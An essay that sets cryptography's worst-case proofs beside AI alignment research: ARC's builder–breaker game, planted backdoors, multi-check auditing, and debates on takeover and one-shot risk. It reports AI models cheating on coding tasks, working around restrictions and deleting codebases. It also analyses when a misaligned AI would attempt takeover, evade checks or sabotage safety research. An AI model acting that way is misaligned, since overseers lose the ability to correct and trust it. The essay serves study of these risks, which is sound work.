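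A cryptographer can use this adversary as a component of a new program, D, which has to decide whether a string y is random or came from G. D takes the adversary's two messages, picks one at random, encrypts it with y, and checks whether the adversary guesses correctly which one it was. If y is random, the ciphertext is random too, whichever message was encrypted, so the adversary wins exactly half the time. If y came from G, the adversary wins with probability 1/2 + ε. D answers "generator" whenever the adversary wins, so its probability of giving that answer is higher by ε for generator output than for random strings. Unless ε is negligible, D can tell the two apart well enough to contradict the assumption about G. So if the assumption is true, no such adversary exists.

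This argument holds however the adversary works, so it covers methods that nobody has invented, which testing cannot do. It still depends on the assumption about G, which cryptographers have reduced, for some generators, to the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but anyone can look for a fast method, and finding one would publicly refute the assumption. By contrast, the security researcher Cormac Herley argues that many claims that a precaution is necessary cannot be refuted.

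The method has even helped cryptographers test defenses against large quantum computers before any exist. In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor integers efficiently. Nobody has built one large enough, but in August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first standards for encryption and signatures meant to withstand such a machine. SIKE was still a candidate in July 2022, when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. SIKE's designers therefore learned of their mistake before a large quantum computer was built, although they were lucky that the flaw could also be exploited with a conventional computer.

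### What the proofs foresaw and what they missed

The best evidence for this method is an attack that theorists had already planned for. In the basic game, the adversary cannot have anything decrypted. Moni Naor and Moti Yung in 1990, and Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon in 1991, studied adversaries who can have any ciphertext they choose decrypted, except the one they are trying to read. This looked far-fetched, since a sensible company would not decrypt messages for strangers.

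In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher of Bell Labs showed that web servers were doing something close to it. Servers that used SSL, the protocol that protected online purchases, checked whether a decrypted message began with two particular bytes, and many sent back an error if it did not. An attacker who has recorded a ciphertext c of an unknown message m can pick a number s and send the server c·s^e mod N, which decrypts to m·s mod N. If no error comes back, he knows that m·s mod N begins with the right bytes and so lies within a narrow range, which restricts what m can be. Each reply is only a yes or a no, but after about a million of them he can work out m and read the customer's session.

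Theorists had therefore described the right adversary seven years before anyone demonstrated the danger. They had also been looking for schemes that could withstand such an adversary, and Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup presented a practical one with a proof at the same conference in 1998. But web servers were already using a scheme without such a proof, so customers were exposed even though the right definition had existed for years.

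Proofs have worked less well against leaks that the game leaves out. In 1996, Paul Kocher showed how to recover secret keys by timing a computer. RSA decryption raises a number to a secret power, and a simple program works through the bits of that power, doing an extra multiplication for each 1. The time it takes therefore depends on the key. The game doesn't include timing, so a proof about it misses this leak, as the proof for the 20-character password did. In 2001, James Manger found a similar problem with OAEP, a method of preparing messages for RSA that was supposed to defeat attacks like Bleichenbacher's. If a server revealed which step of decryption had failed, he could decrypt a message with only about 1,000 queries.

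After people found that cryptographic systems were leaking secrets, programmers began trying to write code whose running time does not depend on those secrets, and theorists added some kinds of leak to their models.

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two mathematicians who work on cryptography, collected complaints of this sort in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004). They thought the phrase promised too much. A proof by reduction can contain mistakes like any other, and the original proof for OAEP, from 1994, had a gap that Shoup pointed out only in 2001. Others then found a different proof that worked for RSA. A reduction can also be too loose to be of practical use. Suppose the fastest known way to factor a number takes 2^80 steps, and a reduction converts any attack into a factoring method that takes 2^40 times as long. An attack of 2^41 steps, which would take about 37 minutes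 at a billion steps a second, would then imply only a factoring method of 2^81 steps. That is slower than the fastest known method, so the reduction does not rule out the attack.

Oded Goldreich, one of the founders of theoretical cryptography, defended rigorous analysis against Koblitz and Menezes in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006). They were right to object to the name "provable security", but their examples also count in favour of the method. Shoup, for instance, could find the gap in the OAEP proof because the proof had been written down.

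### A builder and a breaker

In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists correction. He alternates between thinking of a training method that might prevent this and thinking of a plausible story in which the method fails. He rejects the method if he finds one such story, even if he has no idea how likely it is. This is a much higher standard than working in practice, but he thinks it may be easier to work with, since he can test an idea on very simple imaginary cases in an afternoon instead of waiting for an experiment. He guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could come up with a plausible failure.

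*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this into a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". Its example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI operates the machinery, and one part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. People rate the forecast videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video they rate highest. A plan that leaves a convincing fake in place of the diamond would therefore be rated highly. To forecast the outcome correctly, the predictor must in some sense contain the information that the diamond is gone. The problem is to train another component, the reporter, to pass that information on when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

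The builder begins with an obvious proposal of training the reporter on easy cases, where people are certain what happened, and hoping that it will also answer hard questions truthfully.

The breaker now describes a world in which this might fail, where the predictor reasons with one Bayes net (a web of variables connected by probabilities) and people reason with another. The builder says a good reporter would look up what the predictor has inferred about the diamond and translate it into human terms. The breaker responds with a bad reporter that works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. In every easy case the person is right, so the two reporters give identical answers and training does not favor the good one. They disagree only in the case that matters, when the video would fool a person.

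The builder can argue that the breaker's world is impossible or that training would find the good reporter. If he can't, he loses the round and needs a new proposal. He might ask one person to operate the vault and try to fool the others, then use the operator's account of what happened as the right answer. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. But if the operator could have exploited any of 100 weaknesses in the camera, the breaker can suppose a reporter that imitates a viewer who checks all 100. That reporter would give the right answers throughout training but miss any trick that no human could understand.

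The Alignment Research Center opened the game to the public in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Sam Marks, one of the winners, suggested penalising a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world has changed only a little. Suppose a robber puts up a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond, and does it faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames. A truthful reporter gives nearly the same account of the ninth and tenth attempts, while one that imitates a viewer abruptly changes its answer because the viewer no longer sees the screen go up. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but greatly changes the world it describes, so the truthful reporter's answers may change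 more abruptly than the imitator's.

ARC described most of the proposals in families, together with the counterexample that defeated each one. The counterexamples provided real feedback quickly, but they were judged less strictly than attacks in cryptography. Anyone can check the attack on simple RSA with a pocket calculator, whereas a breaker wins a round of this game when the players agree that his story is plausible. *My research methodology* concedes that a theorist can write out every point and line of a network on which an algorithm is slow, but can't do the same for a whole world. Christiano replies that cryptographers also started with stories about how somebody might learn about a secret, and only gradually arrived at formal definitions.

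He also gives an example of a story he rejected. He had imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating physics in full detail, then noticed that this is impossible when the computer is part of what it has to simulate. A weaker version, in which the AI uses concepts that are alien to people, still seemed plausible to him. The example shows that a story can fail, though in this case he was judging his own.

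### Reasons for assuming the worst

Many people find worlds like the breaker's absurd, because no real neural network does inference with a tidy Bayes net. Whether this matters depends on why the breaker made that assumption. In 2021, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguished several reasons for making worst-case assumptions, after noticing that he had been confusing two of them.

Sometimes an opponent is searching for the worst case, as a misaligned AI would if it were trying to get a harmful plan past its reviewers. But gradient descent does not search for an AI that kills people, so the mere possibility of a dangerous AI is weak evidence that training will produce one. If half of the AIs that training might produce are safe, there is an even chance of getting a safe one. People therefore have to argue about how common the dangerous ones are.

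A cryptographer who assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message usually doesn't believe that anyone is spied on so thoroughly. Cryptographers make the assumption because it is simple to work with, and because a scheme that is safe under it will also be safe when the eavesdropper reads less. Shlegeris also mentions people who think disaster is unlikely but focus on unusually bad scenarios because their work could change the outcome there, and people who worry about many small dangers. If there are a hundred independent dangers with a 1% chance each, the chance that at least one occurs is 63%.

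The breaker's Bayes net is a worst-case assumption, like those cryptographers make. A method that works only if networks don't reason this way depends on a fact nobody has established, and the builder would rather not rely on it. So calling the story unrealistic doesn't answer the breaker's objection to the method. The builder's defeat also isn't evidence that real AI systems will lie about diamonds. People on both sides of the argument over superintelligence tend to forget one of these two points.

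The cryptographer's assumption is useful only if the problem can still be solved under it. One reader of Shlegeris's list objected that in machine learning it usually can't, because no method can learn anything from data that could be completely arbitrary. Another replied that a more modest goal may still be achievable in the worst case. No method can guarantee good predictions about an arbitrary world, but some guarantee doing nearly as well as the best of a given set of strategies would have done. He hoped that building a robot that doesn't deliberately kill its owner was a similarly modest goal, but nobody has shown that it is. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges in its summary of its method that a worst-case researcher may miss solutions that exploit some helpful regularity of real networks, and accepts this in return for being able to consider many ideas quickly.

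### Estimating disasters without waiting for them

By 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had turned to a problem on which it could get numerical results. Developers estimate how often a network fails by running it on samples, but as the example of a billion tests a second showed, running N samples gives them almost no information about failures much rarer than one in N. ARC wants to calculate the rate of such failures from the network's weights instead. Its researchers conjecture that anything one can estimate by random sampling can be estimated at least as well by analysing the computation itself, which they call the matching sampling principle. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains that such an analysis must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

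So far they have done this for a very simple kind of network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, took networks with random weights and tried to calculate their average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve. Their algorithm starts with a mathematical summary of all the inputs and works out, one layer at a time, how the weights change it, without running any input through the network. The summary consists of cumulants, numbers that describe a distribution's averages, how its values vary together, and then its increasingly fine departures from a bell curve. Keeping more cumulants generally improves the estimate in a wide network but takes longer.

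Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to get an error of about ε in a network of width n. The team proved that its best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε is small enough, the number of layers is fixed and the functions inside the network are polynomials. In experiments with ordinary, non-polynomial functions and a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The theory also predicted that the algorithm would stop improving with width without two technical corrections, and this happened when the team left them out.

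The result for rare events is the most relevant to safety. The team gave the network a last step that fires only when a value exceeds 3, and estimated how often it would fire. With the same computation, sampling could have run the network 5,695 times, and for events rarer than one in 5,695 it does worse than answering "never". The team's method had a typical error of under 30% for events a hundred times rarer, about one in 570,000.

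Anyone can check these figures without accepting ARC's views about superintelligence. The organisation has published its code, and according to its blog, it started a contest in 2026 with the competition site AIcrowd for outsiders to improve on its algorithms. But Wu and colleagues say that their guarantees hold only for untrained networks, which have random weights, and a useful AI does not. Using their estimates to train a small network to imitate another worked slightly less well than the standard method. Nobody has a formula for a catastrophe either, which is harder to define than an output above 3.

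The guarantees are also about the average random network, so they do not yet cover the worst case. That case may be hard to cover, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing useful beyond what it does when run. If a network's weights could hide a dangerous algorithm in this way, inspecting them would not reveal it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. ARC admits that its researchers do not fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and calls continued failure "a huge red flag".

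In *Returning to ARC*, written when he came back to run the organisation, Christiano (2026) gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers superfluous. He calls the programme "a specific and falsifiable technical bet" and thinks that if it fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will know within six to 12 months. This answers the testability objection unusually directly, but the claim ARC can falsify so soon is about explaining neural networks. The programme could fail completely without showing whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

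### Proofs about the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed something closer to a cryptographic proof. Their approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. Others can check this proof. For an AI that runs a chemical plant, it might show that a tank has less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of exceeding its pressure limit.

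Like a cipher's proof, this proof would cover actions that nobody had thought to test, but it would be only as good as its model of the world. If the model omits corrosion, the tank may burst even though the proof is valid. The problem is worse if the AI searches for the plan that performs best according to the model, because it will tend to favour plans that exploit the model's mistakes. Kocher's attack relied on measuring time, which theorists had left out of a game with four steps. A model of everything a general-purpose AI might affect would have to leave out much more.

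Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the idea with a £59 million programme, designed by Dalrymple, for applications such as power grids, which engineers already know how to model. Such verification is plausible for a single-purpose controller. As of 2026, nobody appears to have produced such a proof for a general-purpose AI acting in the open world. Developers who want to argue that one is safe can offer only a safety case, a structured argument based on many kinds of evidence.

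### Whether deep learning has anything like factoring

Some AI safety researchers doubt that cryptography is the right model. A cipher is a few lines of algebra designed so that people can reason about it. A large neural network has perhaps trillions of weights that nobody designed individually, and no accepted theory explains what they do. A program can check whether an adversary has guessed a message, but not whether an AI is deceiving its users. These critics add that people who protect real computer networks seldom look for airtight guarantees, and that encryption is a small part of their work, since even a perfect cipher can't protect a company whose employees are careless with the keys.

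People usually reply that cryptography also rests on unproved assumptions. If P = NP, which mathematicians doubt but cannot rule out, no public-key encryption is secure. Christiano does not expect a proof of safety either. In *My research methodology*, he hopes at best for a convincing argument, followed by some years in which people search unsuccessfully for a plausible failure, and then experimental work, which he expects to far exceed the theoretical work.

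This reply is correct, but it makes the two fields sound more alike than they are. Factoring can be stated in a sentence, mathematicians worked on it for centuries before RSA gave them a financial motive, and anyone can check a solution by multiplying the factors together. Nobody has yet stated the assumption that a training method yields honest AI as clearly, and only a small number of people have spent a few years trying to break proposals for it. ARC's estimation problems are easier to check, because an outsider can prove ARC wrong about its best method by taking a random network and beating the published error with the same computing budget. But ARC has not yet managed to write down the assumption that would connect those problems to a trained AI.

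## The case for building, testing and correcting

AI companies train a model, test it, release it, find out what goes wrong and correct the next version, without waiting for a theory of the kind ARC is looking for. Defenders of this method, called iterative development, say it has made many dangerous technologies safe, often before anyone fully understood them.

### Safety through use

Barnett and colleagues, whose company Mechanize wants AI to automate most work, argue against Yudkowsky and Soares that technologies become safer through building, testing and correcting. Manufacturers sold cars without a mathematical proof that they were safe, and engineers responded to crashes with better brakes, seat belts and airbags. The US death rate from crashes per mile driven is now less than a tenth of what it was in the early 1920s. Barnett and colleagues say that aircraft and electricity became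 safer in the same way, and that language models are following the pattern. Between GPT-1 and GPT-5, OpenAI released models, observed problems and patched them. The models became much better at following instructions, although nobody discovered a general solution to alignment in those years.

Using a system also exposes failures that nobody had imagined. Cryptographers learned about timing leaks from real computers, and programmers learned about buffer overflows from real attacks. Security engineers have therefore learned much of what they know by building, testing and correcting, the method that advocates of worst-case design distrust.

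Testing and correcting AI systems doesn't help if the first serious failure kills everyone. Barnett and colleagues answer that AI will pass through a long middle range between being powerless and being able to take over the world. They compare AI in this range to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down or control like a simple tool, but which could not wipe out humanity. These systems will be able to resist control in only some circumstances, so people will see them misbehave and can correct them. Barnett and colleagues would expect the same if people genetically engineered their children to be more intelligent. After many generations the enhanced humans could defeat everyone else, but people would have met many less enhanced generations first.

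Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, gave a more detailed version of the argument in the discussion under his post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He expects AI agents to do the work of an intern, then of a junior employee, then of a manager in charge of other agents. For a tendency to work against people to stay hidden, the agents would have to conceal it perfectly at every stage while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks it much likelier that people would see larger and larger failures. People might explain these failures away, with very bad results, but humanity would then have "had many shots and missed them all".

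Language models are weaker evidence for this argument than cars, because they have improved mostly in ordinary use. One reader told Barak that developers should first get failures close to zero on problems they already claim to have under control, such as agents deleting a whole codebase. The reader saw no reason to trust methods that still failed on these problems to solve much harder ones.

### Before and after

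*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) divides the future of AI into two periods. In the earlier one, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. In the later one, a superintelligence could kill everyone, so it must never try. Engineers can test their methods only in the earlier period, but the methods have to work the first time they are used in the later one.

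In an online supplement, which a reader reproduced under Barak's post, they compare this to choosing a colleague, Bob, as dictator of a country. You could first test him as mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople could still beat him up or take away his job, so his good behaviour there would be poor evidence of what he would do with an army. Barak replied that many Bobs would hold real power before anyone gave one a country. One might govern a real town, and a later one a province.

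Critics often assume that the argument depends on a sudden leap in ability. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk*, wrote that people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, disagreed in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He imagines an asteroid detected so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Space agencies have relevant experience, but everyone dies if the attempt fails. Similarly, a weak AI that tried to take over and failed would teach people something, but they would still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

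Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses the fall of France as an example. France spent the 1930s building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts based on the lessons of the First World War. It left a gap at the Ardennes forest because its generals expected a German army to take at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, which would give French troops time to get into position. In May 1940 the Germans came through before the French were ready, and France fell. The invasion was continuous, with one battalion crossing the border after another, but France could not rebuild its defences between one battalion and the next.

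The example shows that a gradual process can still be too fast to correct, but not that a single try usually fails. A reader pointed out under *Irretrievability* that the invasion was also Germany's only try, and it worked.

*On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, separates the claim that people will get only one critical try from the claim that they cannot learn enough beforehand. The argument for disaster needs both. For example, somebody who drinks from a new bottle of water has one try at not being poisoned and would learn nothing from failing, but the water is very unlikely to contain poison. Astronauts landed on the moon at the first attempt, after engineers had learned enough from situations with less at stake.

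Paul Christiano accused Yudkowsky of sliding from the first claim to the much stronger claim that people can learn nothing beforehand. But *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, accepts that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. Several readers who argued about the accusation in 2026 concluded that the real disagreement is about whether people will learn enough. A comment on *The rocket alignment problem part 2* suggests that Yudkowsky must think people can learn far less from safe experiments about alignment than about other kinds of engineering. The commenter thought this was conceivable but would bet against it.

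Perhaps no single AI will ever be able to take over. Carlsmith thinks people should aim for this by spreading power widely and improving defensive technology. But defending against a superintelligent hacker may require other superintelligences, which might then be able to take over if they coordinated. Collier doubts that any given level of intelligence would be enough for a takeover. Biologists told her that the bioengineering in such scenarios would take many slow experiments, and a takeover would also depend on how people and other AI systems responded.

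### How fast and how alike

For iteration to work, people have to correct AI faster than it becomes dangerous. A reader of *Irretrievability* compared this to a problem in control theory, in which a controller loses a system that drifts off course faster than the controller can bring it back. The number of corrections people can make is about the time AI spends in the middle range divided by the time they need to notice a fault, find its cause, retrain the model and release it. If each correction takes three months, a middle range of four years allows 16 corrections, and one of six months allows two.

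METR, which measures AI capabilities, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Barak assumes that this length quadruples every year. At that rate, AI would take four years to go from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working year, which are about 250 times as long. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found a doubling time of about four months on one version of METR's measure. That would shorten the four years to less than three, which is still enough time for around 11 corrections of three months each. But task length is only a rough guide to an AI's power, and progress could speed up as AI does more of the research.

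The story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book moves much faster. Developers give an AI called Sable a new way of using many processors at once and leave it to think for 16 hours overnight, and it works out how to escape. Barak doesn't believe that an alignment technique would work one day and fail completely after such a run. In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier called the story a radical discontinuity, and a reader replied that Sable differed from earlier models only in degree. Collier asked why, in that case, studying the earlier models' failures wouldn't help people contain Sable.

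Her question raises the other condition, that lessons from one system apply to the next. Barak imagines a series of increasingly capable models and expects people to learn from each how to align the next. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes a critic who similarly imagines people aligning a fairly weak AI, then using it to help align a stronger one, and so on. This works if successive models are alike in whatever causes the failure. Barak assumes that future systems will be scaled-up versions of current ones. He expects superintelligence to take longer to arrive if it needs a completely different approach, but in that case the lessons may be out of date.

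Yudkowsky and Soares expect that one lesson will not carry over, because an AI that cannot win a conflict with people has a reason to behave well whatever it wants, and it loses that reason once it can win. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 and continued good behaviour at w. It will attempt a takeover when its chance of success is greater than w. If it expects to keep its position and grow stronger, w might be 0.9, and it would behave well until it was 90% sure of winning. If it expects its developers to replace it next month, w might be 0.05, and it would attempt a takeover with a 10% chance of success. Such an attempt would fail nine times out of ten, and the failure would warn people.

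Barak's view is more plausible if early misaligned systems are impatient or bad at hiding. He thinks it unlikely that a model would care only about taking over the world, identify with future models and wait for one of them to act. A reader replied that monitoring may catch many weak schemers and still not face its real test until an AI can take over, and that nobody could repeat this test after failing it. Barak could be right about the first misaligned systems and the reader about a later one.

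People also have to act on the warnings they get. According to a comment under *Irretrievability*, at least two people had described in classified reports how a reactor like Chernobyl's could explode under the conditions in which Chernobyl's did in 1986. The technical fix seemed too expensive, so the manuals told operators to avoid those conditions, but the control room did not display the number they needed to do so.

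### What clean tests can show

Suppose developers have corrected every fault they know of, and the new model passes n tests without a failure. If the model had probability p of failing each test, its chance of passing all n would be (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. (The car dealership's figure of one theft in 1,000 came from the same rule.) If the model passes a million tests, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about three in a million, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a billion uses. That may be acceptable if the failure is a rude answer, but not if it is help with a biological weapon.

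The rule assumes that the tests are independent. If a million test questions are variations on 100 situations, and the model always behaves the same way in each situation, the developers have in effect run only 100 tests. The upper bound is then 3%, or 30 million failures in a billion uses.

Building, testing and correcting also assumes that conditions in use match those in the tests. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA launched in 1992 and lost 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best explanation is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded. Engineers can put a probe in a vacuum chamber, but they cannot reproduce 11 months of weightlessness on Earth. The assumption would also fail for an AI that recognises when people are testing it.

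Even when both assumptions hold, testing may take too long. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA explained this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A common standard for systems that keep an airliner in the air is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli also found that excessive testing would still be needed with models that predict a program's future reliability from the rate at which engineers find and fix its bugs. This is awkward for iterative development, because each correction creates a new program, and the old program's failure-free record is only indirect evidence about the new one.

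Airliners still fly because engineers rely on careful design, reviews and simple backup systems as well as testing. AI developers can also accumulate operating hours faster than NASA can, since a million copies of a model would together run for three billion hours in about four months. For a popular model, getting enough hours is easier than making sure they include the situations in which it would do the most harm.

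Some flaws would survive any practical amount of testing. Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Suppose a bank hires a company to train a model that decides on loans. The company secretly adds a step that checks each application for a digital signature, a pattern that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company can make tiny changes to an application to give it a valid signature, and the model will then approve the loan. The bank can try as many applications as it likes, but it would have to forge a signature to trigger the flaw, so any efficient test that found the flaw would also break the signature scheme.

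The theorem assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that a dishonest trainer designs the flaw and keeps the key. It also assumes that the bank can only run the model on inputs, since somebody who read the model's code might notice the extra step. Goldwasser and her colleagues hid flaws even from people who can see all the weights, but only in certain simple networks and under further assumptions. Ordinary training by gradient descent involves no secret key, so the theorem does not show that such training produces undetectable flaws. But it does refute the idea that enough testing will find any flaw. In 2024, however, Goldwasser and another group of colleagues showed that for some simple tasks a user can remove the effect of such a flaw without detecting it.

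### Several checks at once

Developers can also combine several imperfect checks. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) compares them to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. Developers train a model to be helpful and honest, then audit it in many ways at once. They might look for signs of bad intentions in its internal workings and try to provoke it into misbehaving. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. Once the warning signs stop, they release the model and keep monitoring it. If attempts keep failing in the same way, they change the plan.

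Anthropic had already done this on a small scale. Partly trained versions of its model Claude 3.7 cheated on programming tasks, and the company adjusted the training, which reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it. It believes half a dozen good checks should catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in early AGI, meaning systems about as capable as human experts. It relies on these checks and largely gives up on confident arguments from principle that a model is safe, because it doesn't expect the necessary theory to be ready in time.

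Suppose each of three checks misses 10% of misaligned models. If the checks fail independently, only 0.1% of misaligned models will get past all three, and only one in a million would get past six. But a single ability might let a model defeat every check, just as a thief who could read the disk could collect all seven of Yudkowsky's hidden keys. If 2% of misaligned models can do this, the combined miss rate cannot fall below 2%. With checks that are otherwise independent and still miss 10% each, it will be 2.05% for three checks and 2.00% for six. Halving the share of models that can defeat every check would therefore reduce the miss rate far more than doubling the number of checks.

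Software engineers have tried to make programs fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers separately write 27 versions of the same program, then ran them all on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli concluded that demonstrating independence at the level life-critical software needs would take the same impossible amount of testing.

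Anthropic calls its checks "largely-independent" and wants researchers who know all of them to build misaligned models that try to evade them. If the checks caught all 150 of 150 such models, the true miss rate could still be as high as 2% (the 95% upper bound is about 3/n after n trials with no misses). Supporting a miss rate of one in a million would take three million catches in a row, and the deliberately misaligned models would have to be representative of models that go wrong by accident. Anthropic accepts that a failed attack on the checks is only "indirect and contingent" evidence of safety.

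Retraining a model until it passes also weakens the checks, because it favours models that can evade them. Suppose the checks miss 2% of misaligned models and pass every aligned one, and training attempts are independent. If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, about 2% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If 99% of attempts do, about two-thirds of the models that pass will be misaligned. In that case, developers would need around 34 attempts on average to get a model that passes, so they should be suspicious of a pass that follows a long series of failures.

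Anthropic gives the same warning. It thinks developers with excellent and varied checks might repeat the cycle thousands of times, while those with only two or three checks might be unlucky after a few repetitions. It adds that any estimate depends on how common one believed misalignment to be beforehand, and optimists and pessimists disagree widely about that.

The means of correction can also fail. In November 1982, NASA sent a software update to Viking 1, a lander that had been working on Mars for six years, to help with its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another update. Yudkowsky concludes that being able to send updates did not make Viking 1 a machine that engineers could walk over to and repair. A misaligned AI, unlike a lander, might also cut off updates on purpose.

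Anthropic does not expect its plan to work indefinitely. A system much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might get around the checks in ways no human attacker would have thought of. The company hopes that by then AI systems at the level of human experts will be doing much of the safety research. If the checks had missed misalignment, those systems could sabotage the research meant to make their successors safe.

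## Whether there is an adversary before a misaligned AI exists

An AI that sabotaged safety research would be an adversary in the full sense. But no such adversary exists until developers have trained a misaligned AI, and before then perhaps nothing is looking for flaws in their training methods. If so, the comparison with security fails at the stage when developers have the most influence over what sort of AI they get.

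Quintin Pope argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that people who train an AI usually have no intelligent opponent. He was replying to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky said that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Pope, who works on alignment, put the chance of disaster at about 5%. As he understands it, the security mindset assumes that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to how hard alignment is and which research is worth doing. He sees no reason to expect that, because most fields are unlike computer security and AI training usually lacks such an opponent.

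### A filter and a training method

Pope compares two things that work 99% of the time. The first is a filter that blocks new attacks on a computer system. If attackers made a million attempts at random, about 10,000 would get through. But once somebody finds an attack that works, others copy it, and soon nearly all of the million attempts get through.

Pope considers a training method that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time to be very close to a full solution. Using the method once does not make it less likely to work the next time, because gradient descent is biased towards the same kinds of solution in every run, whatever the developers have tried before. Pope expects that developers could close most of the remaining gap by training several models and having them check one another.

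If five models each have an independent 1% chance of being misaligned, the chance that three or more of them are is about one in 100,000. But a flaw common to all five could defeat the cross-checking, as with Anthropic's checks.

### What machine learning tolerates

Pope also argues that machine learning systems tolerate changes far better than cryptographic ones. Developers can swap two neighbouring layers of a language model and lose little performance. They can train a model on one task, record how its weights change, and add the same change to another copy to give it the skill. They can often double a model's size without changing anything else. Comparable changes usually break cryptographic systems. If a programmer adds the salt after hashing a password instead of before, the salt becomes nearly useless. Arbital gives the similar example of Enigma, the German cipher machine. In 1926,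 its makers added a wheel that sent each letter back through the other wheels. This made the machine more complicated, but also meant that no letter was ever encoded as itself, which greatly helped codebreakers.

Pope's comparison uses a different standard for each field. If the salt is in the wrong place, every user can still log in, and an ordinary test would find nothing wrong. The mistake matters only when a thief has stolen the password file. Similarly, a language model with two layers swapped still does well on ordinary text, but this average-case result is weak evidence about how the model would handle the rare inputs that an attacker would look for.

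The examples do support a narrower claim, that intuitions from other fields are unreliable in machine learning. Statistical theory led experts to expect, wrongly, that networks with far more weights than they seemed to need would memorise their training data and learn nothing general. In an argument with Christiano, Yudkowsky assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method of training AI to produce images, could not have worked on the first try. According to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, they worked within 24 hours. A commenter under Pope's post had heard rumours that many people had tried similar ideas and failed, and suspected that Goodfellow was just unusually good at it.

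Pope adds that the security mindset would be a terrible way to give children good values. The same commenter, who lived with three small children, suggested that Pope look into childproofing.

### Attacks from users

Pope accepts that AI systems come under attack once people can use them. In 2023, ChatGPT kept to OpenAI's rules in the vast majority of ordinary conversations, but a clever user could quickly get it to break them. The user had to search for situations in which it would do so, because ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards them. By 2026, however, some AI agents were working around restrictions without any user asking them to.

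Pope also denies that good values require perfect robustness. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make anyone behave badly, but that does not mean that nobody is decent. He cares more about whether a person or an AI seeks out such situations or avoids them. People don't want to be tortured into betraying their principles, and they take steps to prevent it. An AI that knew it could be manipulated, and did not want to be, would also try to protect itself. Pope thinks such an AI is far easier to build than one that no input could corrupt.

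The commenter agreed that an AI might protect its values in this way, but expected that it might also resist its operators' attempts to control it. That resistance would do little harm if the AI had the right values, but if its developers had got them slightly wrong, the AI would be defending their mistake. The commenter also objected to treating people as proof that imperfect robustness is good enough, since some people seemed to be on course to create something that would kill everyone, and would regret it afterwards if they could.

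### Never having to fight

Pope concludes that researchers should look for methods that do not create hostile intelligences in the first place. He acknowledges that Yudkowsky shares this goal but thinks it is much harder to achieve.

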